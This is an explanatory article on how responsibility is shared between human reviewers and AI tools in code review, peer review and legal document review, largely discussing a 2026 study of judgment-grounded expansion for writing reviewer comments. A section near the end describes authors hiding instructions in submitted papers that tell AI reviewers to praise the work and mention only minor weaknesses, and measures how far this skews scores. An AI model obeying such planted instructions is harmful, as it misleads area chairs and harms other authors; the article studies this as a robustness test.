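# Shared responsibility between human reviewers and AI in code review and document review

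## What a review is and who answers for it

In a review, someone other than the author examines a piece of work before it goes forward. Programmers review each other's changes to shared code, researchers review papers submitted to conferences and journals, and lawyers review documents before handing them to an opponent in a lawsuit. In each field, the reviewer reads, forms a judgement, usually writes something down, and so contributes to a decision that other people rely on. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do a good part of the reading and nearly all of the writing. That leaves open which parts of a review a person still has to do, and who has to answer for it when the review misses something.

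### How the three kinds of review work

A developer who wants to change a team's shared codebase prepares the change separately and submits it for review. On GitHub, a widely used platform for hosting code, this submission is called a pull request. The reviewers see a "diff", which shows the lines added and removed, and comment on particular lines. The author replies, revises and uploads new versions until the reviewers have no more objections. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into four stages: getting oriented, inspecting the change, discussing and revising it, and deciding whether to merge it into the shared code. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, a reviewer submits each review with one of three decisions. "Comment" leaves general feedback, "approve" signals that the change is ready to merge, and "request changes" flags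 problems that the author should address before merging. Administrators can make approvals compulsory.

Some companies split the approval further. Google describes its own practice as requiring three approvals. Another engineer confirms that the code is correct and understandable, an owner of that part of the codebase agrees that it belongs there, and someone qualified in the programming language confirms that it follows the company's style. One colleague often gives all three. An author who is an owner and holds the language qualification needs only the first approval from somebody else.

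Code review is a lighter process than it once was. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces it from the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976, which had moderators, checklists and face-to-face meetings, to the patches that open-source developers mailed to one another, and then to the pull requests that GitHub popularised after its launch in 2008.

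Peer review of research papers has more stages. The reviewers, mostly researchers in the same field, each write a report on the paper. The authors respond, and the reviewers discuss the paper among themselves and may revise their reports. In computer science, much of this happens at conferences, on a fixed timetable and a very large scale. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, made 13,763 accept-or-reject decisions for its 2026 meeting. ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews behind those decisions, written by 18,054 reviewers, or about four per reviewer.

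An area chair, usually a more senior researcher, then weighs the reports in a "meta-review" and recommends acceptance or rejection. ICML, another machine-learning conference, tells its area chairs to ensure every paper has at least three high-quality reviews. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines*, for papers in computational linguistics, set the same number plus one meta-review. Senior area chairs rank above area chairs. At ICLR, they keep decisions consistent across area chairs and take the hardest cases to the program chairs, who run the whole selection.

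So a reviewer advises and somebody else decides. NeurIPS, a third large machine-learning conference, tells reviewers that they need not reach consensus, though the chairs seldom overrule a unanimous view. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) says that the area chairs' judgement in combining the reviews largely determines which papers appear. But the chairs cannot reread everything in depth, and ICLR tells its reviewers that all three ranks of chair will rely greatly on their expertise.

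Legal document review happens mostly in litigation, during the stage that American lawyers call discovery, when each side must hand over the documents that the other side has properly requested. A company's files may hold hundreds of thousands of emails. Reviewers, often junior or temporary lawyers, tag each document as responsive to the request or not, and as privileged or not (privilege protects, among other things, confidential communication between a lawyer and a client). More senior lawyers settle the doubtful cases and check samples. The set of documents that goes to the other side is called a production, and a lawyer signs for it. The team can make the mistake of withholding evidence that it owed or of disclosing a secret that it was entitled to keep. The reviewers' job is to sort the documents rather than to give feedback, so they write few comments or none.

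### What review is for, besides finding faults

Practitioners have long said that code review has several purposes besides finding defects. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird collected the reasons that developers and managers at Microsoft gave for doing it. Reviewers tidy working code so that the next person can read it, and they offer design feedback, sometimes by proposing a better way to solve the same problem. Reviewers and authors also learn from each other, since an experienced reviewer can teach the author a technique and the author's change can show the reviewer a part of the system they had never opened. One developer Bacchelli and Bird observed added a whole team's mailing list as an optional reviewer, purely so that everybody would know about the upcoming change.

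Common ownership is a related aim. If only one person understands a component, the team is in trouble when that person leaves, and a manager in the same study wanted reviews to train "backup developers" for such components. Google ranks comprehension above correctness among the benefits of review. The reviewer is typically the first person other than the author to read the code, so anything that puzzles the reviewer will probably puzzle many later readers. The comments also stay on file, so an engineer can look up years later why the code was written that way.

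The other two fields have their own side benefits. A good review helps researchers improve a rejected paper before they submit it elsewhere. Lawyers who read a client's emails learn the facts of the case, including the awkward ones.

Even if an AI reviewer finds every defect a human would find, colleagues who don't read the change themselves therefore learn nothing about the component from the review. They might learn some of what they missed if they read the AI's explanation.

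### The parts of a review comment

A review comment is one remark in a review, made up of a key point (what the remark is about), a judgement on that point, and support for the judgement. This division comes from *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* (Lu, Qu and Gurevych, 2026), which traces it to *Argument Mining for Understanding Peer Reviews* (Hua, Nikolov and colleagues, 2019). The 2019 paper treats reviews as arguments, but it labels their statements as evaluation, request, fact, reference or quote. The three-part scheme is a later simplification of its idea.

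A reviewer of a billing program might write, "This crashes for new customers. Line 40 divides the total by the number of past orders, and a new customer has none." The key point is how the code treats new customers, the judgement is that it fails, and the support is the division by zero on line 40, which anyone can check.

Hua and colleagues print an excerpt from a real ICLR review of a paper, in which the reviewer suspected that "a simple, obvious baseline is missing from their experiments". A baseline is an existing or simpler method that researchers test alongside their own to show that theirs does better. The key point here is the choice of comparisons, and the judgement is that this choice falls short. To support the judgement fully, the reviewer would need to name the missing baseline and explain why it is a fair comparison.

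A key point and a judgement on their own make an evaluative claim, such as "the baselines are too weak". An expert may reach the claim quickly and then spend much longer going back through tables and appendices for the passage that proves it. This search looks like the easiest part of the work to hand to a machine.

The parts can also go wrong separately. A reviewer may be right that the baselines are weak but cite a table that does not exist, or may quote the paper accurately to support a complaint that no specialist would share. Checking the support mostly requires reading the document patiently, while checking the judgement requires knowledge of the field. The choice of key points is the hardest part to check because a review does not show which points the reviewer failed to consider.

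### Responsibility and accountability

Responsibility is the duty to do a piece of work properly, and people can divide it. One engineer can be responsible for the correctness of a change and another for its fit with the rest of the system. Accountability is having to explain and justify a decision to others and bear the consequences if it was wrong. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026), a preprint on AI coding tools, cites a definition by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. In his definition, an actor owes an explanation to a forum, the forum may question the actor and pass judgement, and consequences can follow. The forum is the court for a lawyer, and the team and employer for a developer. A conference reviewer answers to the area chair and usually not to the authors, who usually never learn the reviewer's name.

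An AI tool can take over work that a responsible person would otherwise do, but nobody can call it to account. Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, write of tools that "cannot themselves bear responsibility", and Bovens's list shows why. A language model will produce an explanation on request, but the explanation need not match whatever led to the output. Heander and colleagues warn that even a transcript of a model's reasoning may be confabulated. A tool also has no job, licence or reputation to lose. If a firm stops using it or sues the vendor, people and companies bear the consequences.

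Two older ideas describe how accountability can go missing. The "problem of many hands", a phrase the political theorist Dennis Thompson applied to public officials in 1980, arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that no one person seems to be to blame. Review is prone to this even without AI, because the author counts on the reviewer to catch mistakes, the reviewer counts on the automated tests, and the owner of the code looks only at whether the change belongs there. AI involves still more parties, including the vendor and whoever configured the tool. The second idea is the philosopher Andreas Matthias's "responsibility gap". As Farrag and Saber summarise it, the operator of a system cannot fully predict its behaviour, so the conditions for holding the operator responsible are not met, and the machine cannot bear the responsibility either. They also cite Madeleine Elish's "moral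 crumple zone", in which the blame falls on the nearest human, who had little real control.

Review should be a milder case than the one Matthias described, at least where a person sees the AI's output before it takes effect. The reviewer need not have predicted a drafted comment, because they can compare it with the document. This closes the gap only if they have the time and knowledge to make the comparison. An approval, the recorded decision that a change, review or document set may go forward, is poor evidence that they made it. Farrag and Saber point out that an approval on a pull request records that someone with authority performed the act of approving. It does not record what that person understood.

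### Over-reliance and anchoring

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that a proper check would have rejected, such as an AI-written review comment that cites a non-existent table. A reviewer who passes on an accurate comment without reading it has not over-relied in this sense, though the same habit may be behind both acts. An observer therefore needs to know which outputs were wrong to detect over-reliance, and cannot detect it just by asking reviewers how much they trust the tool. Kamalı and colleagues list a related problem, automation bias, among the open problems of AI-assisted code review. Automation bias usually refers to a general tendency to favour what an automated system suggests.

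Anchoring occurs when the first material a person sees influences where they look and what they conclude. The idea comes from the psychology of judgement, above all from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, and a colleague's opinion can anchor a reviewer just as an AI's comments can. Anchoring can also occur without over-reliance. Suppose an AI comments on three functions in a change, and the reviewer checks the comments carefully and rejects all three. The reviewer has not over-relied on the AI, but its comments still anchored the review if the reviewer spent the whole afternoon on those three functions and never opened the fourth, which contained the bug.

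### Three orders of work

How exposed a reviewer is to either risk probably depends a good deal on who goes first, the person or the AI.

The reviewer may make the judgment and leave the writing to the AI. In what Lu and colleagues call judgment-grounded expansion, the reviewer supplies an evaluative claim and the AI expands it into a full comment with support from the document. In code review, the AI may instead write the edit that the reviewer requests in a comment. Anchoring should be weak on the main verdict, because the reviewer reached it before seeing any AI text. The danger is that the reviewer will accept weak support for that verdict, since someone who already believes a conclusion has little reason to scrutinize the evidence for it.

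In another arrangement, the AI comments and the person edits, keeping some remarks, correcting others and discarding the rest. A simple version of this is older than language models. *Critique*, by Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs, describes Google's in-house review tool, in which automatic analysers inspect every change and a reviewer who agrees with a finding clicks a "Please fix" button to turn it into a comment for the author. Both the point and the judgement come from the software, and the reviewer only agrees. This is harmless when the analyser flags stray spaces. But a language model can comment on anything, including design and novelty, and the reviewer sees its opinion before fully forming their own. The order is much the same when software sorts legal documents and lawyers then check them.

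When the person writes and the AI checks, the reviewer finishes a draft alone, and the software then looks for vague, mistaken or rude remarks and for missing points. The reviewer decides what to change. This order saves the least labour because the person still does the judging and writing. It also carries the risk that a reviewer will take a lack of warnings as proof that the review is sound.

An end-to-end review is one that an AI writes from the document alone. It falls under the AI-first order if a person edits it afterwards, and otherwise has no human reviewer.

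In software, the author may also be an AI. Dorner and colleagues treat authorship and review as separate scales, each running from fully human to fully automated. A reviewer of AI-written code cannot ask a colleague what the change was meant to achieve. Heander and colleagues note that the reviewer is often also the co-author, having worked with the AI to produce the code. In that case, only its author has read the change so far.

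## Judgment-grounded expansion: the reviewer makes the claim, the AI writes the comment

A reviewer who submits a review written end to end by AI will struggle to defend it, because none of its judgements began with them. Lu and colleagues cite research that also found such reviews to be similar across different papers, contain failures of verification, and be open to manipulation. An existing compromise is "writing expansion", in which a reviewer types a fragment and the AI lengthens it into a full comment. But the term is so broad that a reviewer who typed "experiments" and pasted in whatever came back could claim to be using it. Lu and colleagues complain that nobody had properly specified what the reviewer must put in or how they check the output, and judgment-grounded expansion is their attempt to specify both.

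### From one claim to several drafts

The reviewer must supply at least an evaluative claim, which needs both a key point, such as "novelty", and a judgement, such as "strength". Given only the key point, the AI would have to decide whether the novelty was good or bad, and the reviewer is supposed to make that decision. The reviewer may add more, such as a table number or a suggestion for the authors.

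The prototype shows the paper on one side of the screen and a panel for claims on the other. Suppose the reviewer types "The novelty is clear". The software first prompts a language model for two to five angles, which are different things the claim could plausibly refer to in this paper. For novelty, one angle might be a new dataset and another a new training method. The software then sends the model a separate request for each angle, containing the paper, the claim and that angle, and gets back one draft comment. The reviewer gets a candidate set of drafts that differ in substance. Lu and colleagues split the work into two steps because several comments written directly from the same claim might all paraphrase one idea. They treat how many drafts to show as a separate statistical problem.

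The prototype uses GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that others can run on their own machines. Lu and colleagues think open models suit conference reviewing better because they are more transparent and easier to deploy. They also blocked the system's access to the web, where it might have found published reviews of the same papers.

### The four checks and their repairs

The reviewer now enters the generate-check-refine loop, where they compare a draft with what they meant and with the paper under review, then accept it, reject it or ask for a better one. Lu and colleagues set out four checks in a fixed order and give a repair for each kind of failure.

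| Check | What the reviewer asks | Repair if the draft fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the draft address my key point and my judgement on it? | Repeat the claim and have the AI write a new draft |
| Specification | Is the draft as specific as I intended? | Restate the claim in more detail |
| Evidence | Is the cited material really in the paper, and does it support the claim? | Ask for different evidence if the AI invented it, or for stronger or additional evidence if it is too thin |
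| Reasoning | Does the draft explain why the evidence supports the claim? | Ask the AI to develop the argument |

Checking relevance and specification first saves work, because the reviewer doesn't need to find the table a draft cites if the draft is about the wrong experiment. A draft fails on relevance if it discusses the dataset when the reviewer complained about the baselines, and on specification if it discusses the experiments in general when the reviewer meant one missing comparison. Only the reviewer can make these two checks, because nobody else knows what they meant.

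When checking the evidence, the reviewer first looks for hallucination, which is content the model made up, and then considers whether the evidence matches what they would have cited themselves. A mismatch may not be an error, because the AI may have found a better passage than the one the reviewer remembered. In that case, the reviewer only has to decide whether the passage is sufficient. This is sensible, but it means a reviewer can end up vouching for a passage they hadn't noticed until the AI cited it.

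Some comments, such as "The paper lacks human evaluation," have no passage to cite because they describe something missing. When Lu and colleagues automated the evidence check for simulated tests, they told the model to mark such comments as needing no evidence. A human reviewer should still look through the whole paper, because the evaluation may be in an appendix and there is no other way to rule that out.

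Lu and colleagues also wrote the repairs as instructions for the simulated tests. After a relevance failure, the AI starts from scratch. After an evidence failure, it must keep the key point and judgement and replace only the evidence. After a reasoning failure, it must also keep the evidence and change only the explanation. In principle, fixing the evidence or the explanation therefore doesn't undo what the draft had already got right.

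People do not always agree on the result of a check. Two computer science graduate students applied the checks to AI-written comments, using a human-written comment on the same paper to judge what the reviewer had intended. Of the comments they both labelled, they agreed on 72% for relevance and 63% for specification. Agreement may have been lower on these two checks because the students had to guess at a third person's intention. They agreed on evidence for 83% of 35 comments, and in the other six or so, one of them was wrong or they had different ideas of how much evidence was enough. They agreed on reasoning almost every time.

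The loop ends when the reviewer accepts a draft, but the comment may not be ready to send. Lu and colleagues leave the reviewer to adjust the tone and do any other polishing afterwards.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a paper presents a model that identifies tomato diseases from phone photographs, and its authors say farmers could rely on it all season. The reviewer types, "The evaluation is too narrow." The AI drafts three comments, one each on the range of diseases, the conditions in which the authors took the photographs, and the choice of rival models.

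The reviewer had been uneasy about the photographs, so they turn to that draft. It reads, "The evaluation does not support season-long use. According to Section 5, the authors took every test photograph at one farm in August." The draft passes on relevance, because it criticises the evaluation for being narrow, and on specification, because the reviewer did have the photographs in mind. But when the reviewer checks Section 5, they find that the photographs came from three farms between May and September, so the draft's evidence is hallucinated.

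The reviewer asks for different evidence, and the AI returns a second draft: "According to Appendix B, the authors discarded photographs taken in rain or poor light, about 40% of the total, before testing. Farmers will often have to take photographs in these conditions, so they would probably get lower accuracy than reported." The reviewer finds the passage in Appendix B, with the same percentage. The passage is relevant to the claim, and the draft explains how. The reviewer accepts the draft and, outside the loop, adds a request for results on the discarded photographs.

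If the reviewer had not checked Section 5, the authors would have received a confident statement that anyone with the paper could disprove. They would have pointed out the error in their response, and the area chair might reasonably have trusted the rest of the review less.

The example ended well, but the loop has no step at which the reviewer asks whether to withdraw or soften the claim. When evidence fails a check, the repair leaves the judgement alone and looks for other support. Suppose the reviewer had called the evaluation narrow because they half remembered that the photographs came from one farm. The failed check would then have removed their reason for the claim, and the repair would have supplied another, which in this case was a good one. The reviewer can always reject the draft and think again, but a better procedure would remind them that false evidence can be a reason to reconsider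 the claim as well as the AI's reliability.

### The user study

Lu and colleagues tried the prototype with six PhD students, recruited through an open call and paid in vouchers. All six had reviewed papers before and had at least two years of research experience. Each student reviewed two or three papers close to their own field, after a check that they knew the topic but did not know the paper too well. The papers were anonymised first drafts from ACL Rolling Review. In total, the students reviewed 14 papers and went through the loop 81 times, about six times per paper.

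The students typed short claims, averaging 17.5 words, and nearly nine in ten had fewer than 30 words. Of these claims, 45.7% contained only a key point and a stance, as in "The novelty of this paper is good." Another 34.5% also pointed to something in the paper, such as a section or table, and 19.8% included a suggestion for the authors.

The students accepted a draft at once in 72.8% of the interactions (59), accepted one after refinement in 11.1% (9), and rejected what they were offered in 16.1% (13). When they asked for refinements, they mostly wanted more content in the comment or clarified its focus.

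Lu and colleagues found that a third of the claims that led to rejection were generic or under ten words long, a quarter were hedged or phrased as questions, and a sixth referred to other papers, which the system could not open. These fractions correspond to four, three and two out of 12 claims, although 16.1% of 81 is 13. They conclude that reviewers should give the system clear, definitive and specific claims.

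This only weakly supports the advice about specificity. Of the 81 claims, 37 contained only a key point and a stance. The students rejected drafts only 13 times in all, so they must have accepted comments based on at least 24 of those 37 claims.

The advice to be definitive also has a drawback, because reviewers are often unsure and a good review admits it. If the system handles "the gains come from the larger training set" well and "the gains may come from the larger training set" badly, reviewers will be tempted to claim more than they know. Three hedged claims among the rejections can't establish that the system handles hedging badly, but the possibility would be worth testing before anyone trains reviewers to write definitively.

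After each review, the students answered four questions on a seven-point scale. They preferred the tool to writing from scratch (mean 5.92), were satisfied with the final review (5.69), and were fairly confident that it reflected the points they had meant to raise (5.54). The effort of rewriting or correcting the generated text before submission averaged 4.15, close to the middle of the scale, so accepted drafts still took some work. All four means are consistent with 13 answers per question, one fewer than the number of reviews. Only six people gave these answers, so one enthusiast or sceptic could have shifted the means noticeably.

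In their written answers, the students said they felt responsible for the final review, largely because it came from their own judgements. They found it helpful to have several drafts, though this gave them more to read and compare. They complained that drafts ran long, that refinement sometimes did too little, and that they couldn't combine parts of two drafts.

The students thought the tool was faster than writing from scratch. One said it quickly confirmed the straightforward judgements and left more effort for the uncertain ones. However, Lu and colleagues report no timings. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier study in which reviewers using ChatGPT found it easier to put their judgements into words but saved no time overall, because they had to verify what it wrote. A dedicated tool may well do better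 than a general chatbot, but if the six students did save time, it is unclear whether they saved it on writing or on verifying.

### Good drafts or weak checking

The 72.8% could be excellent or worrying, depending on whether the students traced the evidence back to the paper each time or moved on once a draft seemed plausible. Lu and colleagues planted no false evidence among the drafts and don't report how much invented evidence the students caught unprompted, so readers can't tell how much the students over-relied on the system.

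The drafts were probably mostly good. The students knew the field and had the paper open beside the drafts. They chose each draft they accepted from about four on average, and only that one had to be sound. They could also correct false details while editing, after the loop had ended, and the middling effort score suggests that they did correct some.

Other details suggest weak checking. The main reasons for refinement were missing content and unclear focus, not that the AI had made something up. In the simulated tests, OpenAI's o3-mini judged first drafts by the same GPT-OSS-120B model and failed 37 of the 99 that reached the evidence check. That rate doesn't apply directly to real reviews, because the simulated claims were bare topic labels marked as strengths or weaknesses, the AI wrote one draft for each instead of several, and o3-mini agreed with each human evaluator on evidence only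 72% of the time. Even so, it suggests that reviewers can't safely skip the check.

The study also had no control group, either of students writing reviews by hand or of students editing end-to-end reviews. Students who preferred the tool were therefore comparing it with their memory of ordinary reviewing. Their reports of feeling responsible also lack a comparison. People may feel more responsible when they supply the claim, as Lu and colleagues believe, or conscientious students may feel responsible for any review they submit, however they produced it.

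A better test wouldn't need to be much larger. The experimenters could put a false citation into one draft in five and count how many the reviewers accept. A second group could edit reviews written entirely by AI that contain the same false citations, and a third could write without AI. If the reviewers who began with their own claims caught more of the false citations than the editors did, the case for having reviewers make the claim first would be much stronger. The opposite result would support the worry that people are less critical of evidence for their own verdicts.

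### Who can answer for the evidence

Lu and colleagues argue that the reviewer stays accountable for two reasons. The reviewer starts with their own evaluative claim, so they remain responsible for the stance. They also accept, reject or refine every draft, so they control the quality of the final comments.

The point about stance is mostly right, since the reviewer commits to a view first and nothing in the process turns a complaint into praise. The reviewer also chooses the points, because the AI raises none of its own, so it doesn't help with points the reviewer missed. But a very short claim leaves the AI a lot to fill in. If a reviewer types "the evaluation is weak" and then picks a complaint that had never occurred to them, the AI supplied the specific criticism and the reviewer agreed to it. That is closer than it looks to the Google reviewer who clicks "Please fix" on an analyser's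 finding.

The strength of a judgement can also change. A mildly bothered reviewer may accept a draft that sounds severe because it addresses the right topic and takes the reviewer's side. The relevance check could cover this if the reviewer applies it strictly, but Lu and colleagues do not specifically mention strength, and they leave tone to later editing.

Control over quality depends on the evidence check, which takes the most work and is the easiest to skip. Suppose a reviewer claims that a paper's novelty is good. The system has no web access, so it can support the claim only with the submission's own statements and what the model retains from training. A draft may accurately report that the authors call their method the first of its kind, but this gives the area chair no independent reason to believe that the method is new. A reviewer who knows the field can supply that reason. Without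 that knowledge, the reviewer will get a fluent paragraph that hides the lack of independent evidence.

One could object that people have always delegated this sort of work. A senior lawyer signs a brief that a junior colleague researched, and many reviewers reach a verdict on a first reading and look for supporting passages later. They remain accountable in both cases. Likewise, if a comment turns out to be false, the area chair can question the reviewer about it, whatever software wrote it.

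But then the accountability comes from the conference, which would hold the reviewer answerable whatever the order of work. The order can, however, change whether the reviewer has a good answer. A reviewer who has checked the passage can explain what it shows, while one who accepted the draft on trust can only say that they had an impression and the software supplied a reason for it. The user study recorded that students felt responsible, but it couldn't show whether they could have defended their comments. They apparently reviewed papers that already had reviews, so no real decision depended on what they wrote and no area chair would question them about it.

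In their ethics statement, Lu and colleagues say that the method eases some of the accountability concerns about automatic reviews but does not settle questions of authorship, disclosure or responsibility. It is unclear, for example, whether reviewers should tell the area chair which sentences came from a model, or whether it is enough that the claims were their own. Some conferences forbid reviewers from drafting with AI at all.

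### Earlier writing aids for reviewers

Lu and colleagues also warn that their method may work poorly for less experienced reviewers, because it depends on the reviewer making a reasonable claim and recognising a bad comment. Such reviewers are not rare. *ReviewFlow* (Sun and Chang, 2024) reports that more than half of the associate chairs at CHI 2023, a large conference on human-computer interaction, were new to the role. The paper's tool, also called ReviewFlow, was an earlier attempt to help beginners and gave the AI a different job.

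ReviewFlow follows the routine that its designers saw in many experienced reviewers, who mark up the paper, take notes and then turn the notes into a review. As the beginner reads, GPT-4 generates questions about each section, such as whether the authors justify their method. The beginner highlights passages and writes notes. The software then sorts the notes into a short outline of strengths and weaknesses, and an "expand" button turns the outline into more detailed points. GPT-4 bases this expansion on the reviewer's notes, the current draft and the paper's abstract. The reviewer has therefore already gathered the material, and the AI mainly arranges it. Clicking on a point in the outline brings up the note behind it and scrolls the paper to the highlighted passage. Lu and colleagues describe no such link in their prototype, although it would make their evidence check much quicker.

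Sun and Chang had 16 inexperienced reviewers each review two short papers, one with ReviewFlow and one with a plain editor that also allowed highlights and notes. Two experts rated the reviews written with ReviewFlow as more comprehensive, but not significantly more constructive. Participants spent about 27 minutes reading with ReviewFlow and 19 with the plain editor, and the extra reading may have improved their reviews. Writing took almost the same time, 15.5 minutes with ReviewFlow and 15.7 with the plain editor, yet 11 of the 16 said ReviewFlow had saved them time on writing. The six students in the later study could have misjudged their efficiency in the same way.

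All 16 participants felt in control of the writing. Three never pressed the "expand" button, partly because the longer points seemed to repeat the outline and partly because they feared unwanted content. Participants also worried that the AI might turn a comment that some details were "a little bit unclear" into a claim that the paper lacked clarity. They worried more about other people's reviews than their own. One imagined last-minute reviewers leaving random notes and letting the tool do the rest.

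*MetaWriter* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2024), from an overlapping team, describes software that helps area chairs write meta-reviews. It tags the topics in each report, extracts the main points and drafts the meta-review on request. Users must copy any text they want from the draft by hand, a small obstacle that the designers added to preserve users' sense of agency. However, users need not state a view first, so someone who opens the draft straight away is working in the AI-first order and risks anchoring on the draft.

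The designers tested MetaWriter on 32 people who had reviewed papers but had little experience of meta-reviewing. Each wrote one meta-review with the tool and one without. They finished faster with it, and experts judged that the meta-reviews written with it covered more of the reviewers' points and justified the decisions better. Everyone preferred it to the plain editor, but participants also said that the draft took away some of their agency, and some worried about over-reliance. Chen and colleagues add that the tool raised fears of homogenisation, because the summary could obscure individual reviewers' distinct voices. Sun and colleagues also interviewed six paper authors, who worried that meta-reviewers would neglect their duties as gatekeepers and that trust in peer review would suffer.

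## What the reviewer's claim adds, and how many drafts to show

The study with six students had no comparison group, so it could not test whether starting from the reviewer's claim gives a better review than leaving everything to the AI. A proper comparison needs many reviews and many language models, and few researchers would be willing to complete one, so Lu and colleagues simulated the reviewer. They took 100 human-written reviews from ACL Rolling Review (ARR) and 100 from ICLR, split each into separate comments, and inferred from each comment a claim that could have led to it.

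### Simulating the reviewer

They made the claims in two ways. In the exemplar-based method, a language model reads the human's full comment and some real claims from the user study, then writes a short claim in the style of the real ones. These simulated claims averaged 7.2 words, compared with 17.5 for the real ones, and 68.5% of them contained only a key point and a stance, compared with 45.7% of the real ones. The model may also copy some of the full comment's wording into the claim.

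The aspect-based method shows the AI less of the human comment. An automatic tagger labels the comment's topics, such as "Novelty" or "Methodology", and the AI receives only those labels and the human's verdict (strength or weakness). If the draft is too general, the AI gets a finer label, such as "Baseline" instead of "Comparison". The tagger makes mistakes. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds, is 0.77 out of 1. Lu and colleagues used this method for their main comparison, with one draft per claim.

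The checks are automatic too. A draft passes on relevance and specification only if the tagger finds in it every topic it found in the human comment. OpenAI's o3-mini then judges the draft's evidence and reasoning, with the human comment as a reference.

For the end-to-end reviews, Lu and colleagues gave the same models the same prompt without the claims. They ran twelve open models this way, plus DeepReview, an existing end-to-end system that they could not properly adapt to take claims.

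The design favours expansion in one respect. The expansion prompt lists every strength and weakness in the human review by topic, which also shows the AI how many of each the human found. This guarantees some resemblance to the human review.

### Expansion against end-to-end review

One test checked whether the AI's review implied the same scores as the human's. A model read each AI review and predicted its scores on a scale with half-point steps. On the ARR papers, starting from the reviewer's claims brought more of the predicted overall scores within half a point of the human's for ten of the twelve models. Only six models showed the same improvement on the soundness score, which covers how well a paper supports its claims.

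In another test, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B compared an expanded review with an end-to-end review of the same paper on technical accuracy, analytical depth and constructive value (roughly, how useful the feedback would be to the authors). It judged each pair twice with the order swapped, because LLM judges tend to favour a review based on whether it appears first or second, and it could declare a tie. The table gives the average share of comparisons that each kind of review won on the ARR papers.

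| Criterion | First drafts: expansion | First drafts: end-to-end | After refinement: expansion | After refinement: end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical accuracy | 41.7% | 50.8% | 51.1% | 41.7% |
| Analytical depth | 41.7% | 54.0% | 53.4% | 42.4% |
| Constructive value | 35.9% | 60.2% | 45.7% | 50.1% |

Lu and colleagues lead with the results after refinement, where expansion does better on accuracy and depth but worse on constructive value. They suggest that a claim keeps the AI focused, which leaves less room for technical mistakes. They don't explain why expansion does worse on constructive value. One possible reason is that a label such as "Methodology, weakness" doesn't indicate what the authors should do instead, while an end-to-end reviewer can choose weaknesses it has suggestions for.

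The first drafts lost on all three criteria, so the claim alone was not enough. Expansion did better only after the simulated checks had run and the AI had repaired the drafts, in some cases with a more specific topic. This is mildly encouraging for the generate-check-refine loop, though a real reviewer would have to do the checking.

The results behind the averages also vary widely between models. Expansion won about three-quarters of the accuracy comparisons with two of the models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1 reasoning model, and two-thirds with another of them. Without those three models, end-to-end reviews lead by four to five points on both accuracy and depth. With GPT-OSS-120B, the model in the students' prototype, end-to-end reviews won on all three criteria even after refinement. On the ICLR papers, where Lu and colleagues tried six models, the average lead on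 accuracy shrank to 47.6% against 45.3%.

Refinement also helped drafts do better with the judge but mostly moved them away from the human's verdict. For GPT-OSS-120B, the share of overall scores within half a point of the human's was 66.7% for end-to-end reviews, 76.8% for first drafts from claims, and 64.6% after refinement. Ten of the twelve models did worse on this test after refinement than before it. The first drafts matched the human's verdict best, but the judge preferred end-to-end reviews to them. These results do not show that expansion always wins, and Lu and colleagues do not claim that it does.

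A weak model can do worse with a claim than without one. When Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model in the test, worked from claims, it scored about a fifth lower on BLEU, a standard measure of how many word sequences its comments shared with the human review. Lu and colleagues read its comments and found them generic. For example, it wrote that an evaluation was "not comprehensive", with limited analysis of the performance metrics. From the same input, the much larger Qwen3-32B suggested comparing the results with established cross-language question-answering systems and measuring the effect of translation errors. The claim gives the AI something to look for, but a model that cannot find it in the paper can only restate the claim at greater length.

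Lu and colleagues propose a "judgment-utilization score" to help designers pick a model. They divide each model's result on a test by the best result any model achieved on that test. They do this with and without claims, then average the difference over the tests. Qwen3-32B gained the most. Models that wrote better end-to-end reviews tended to gain less from claims (correlation −0.51, p = 0.08), though with so few models this could be chance. The score depends on which models are in the pool, so it cannot serve as a general ranking.

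### Hidden instructions in the paper

An author can hide instructions to an AI reviewer in a submission. Lu and colleagues took instructions of this kind from earlier research and inserted them into the papers. The instructions were to praise the paper for its novelty, rigour, experiments and impact, and to mention only small weaknesses that are easy to fix. The researchers then measured how much less often the predicted scores fell within half a point of the human score.

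The hidden text affected end-to-end reviews more than expansion. Averaged over ten models, the share of soundness scores close to the human's fell by 38% of its original value for end-to-end reviews and by 21% for expansion. For overall scores, the share fell by 44% and 27%, respectively. A difference is to be expected because an AI that has to write three comments on three weaknesses cannot leave the weaknesses out, regardless of the hidden text.

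It can still play them down, and the hidden text is an instruction to do so. The claims gave GPT-OSS-120B little protection. Its share of close soundness scores fell from 71% to 43% without claims and from 77% to 50% with them, a loss of about 27 points either way. The claims protected Qwen3-8B the most. Its share fell from 60% to 32% without claims but only from 54% to 52% with them.

These were first drafts that nobody had checked. A reviewer who had called the experiments a serious weakness might notice and correct a draft that called them a minor one. But none of the loop's four checks explicitly covers how strong a criticism is, so a tired reviewer could also approve the draft unchanged.

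### Why 62 of 585 is not 72.8%

In the simulation, GPT-OSS-120B wrote 585 first drafts. Of these, 339 passed on relevance, 99 of those also passed on specification, and 62 of those also passed on evidence. All 62 passed on reasoning too, so 10.6% of the first drafts passed on all four criteria. The students, using the same model, immediately accepted a draft in 72.8% of their interactions.

The figures measure different things, so they don't show that the students accepted a great deal of poor work. The students typed a sentence and had about four drafts to choose from, while the simulation produced one draft from a topic label and a verdict. More importantly, a student compared the draft with their own intention, which could change slightly when a draft made a good point they hadn't thought of. The simulation compared it with a comment somebody else had already written, and failed it for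 missing any of that comment's topics.

The automated checks are also unreliable, as Lu and colleagues found by comparing them with the judgements of the two graduate students who applied the same checks.

| Check | Automated check and first student agreed | Automated check and second student agreed | The two students agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 76% | 60% | 72% |
| Specification | 46% | 52% | 63% |
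| Evidence | 72% | 72% | 83% |
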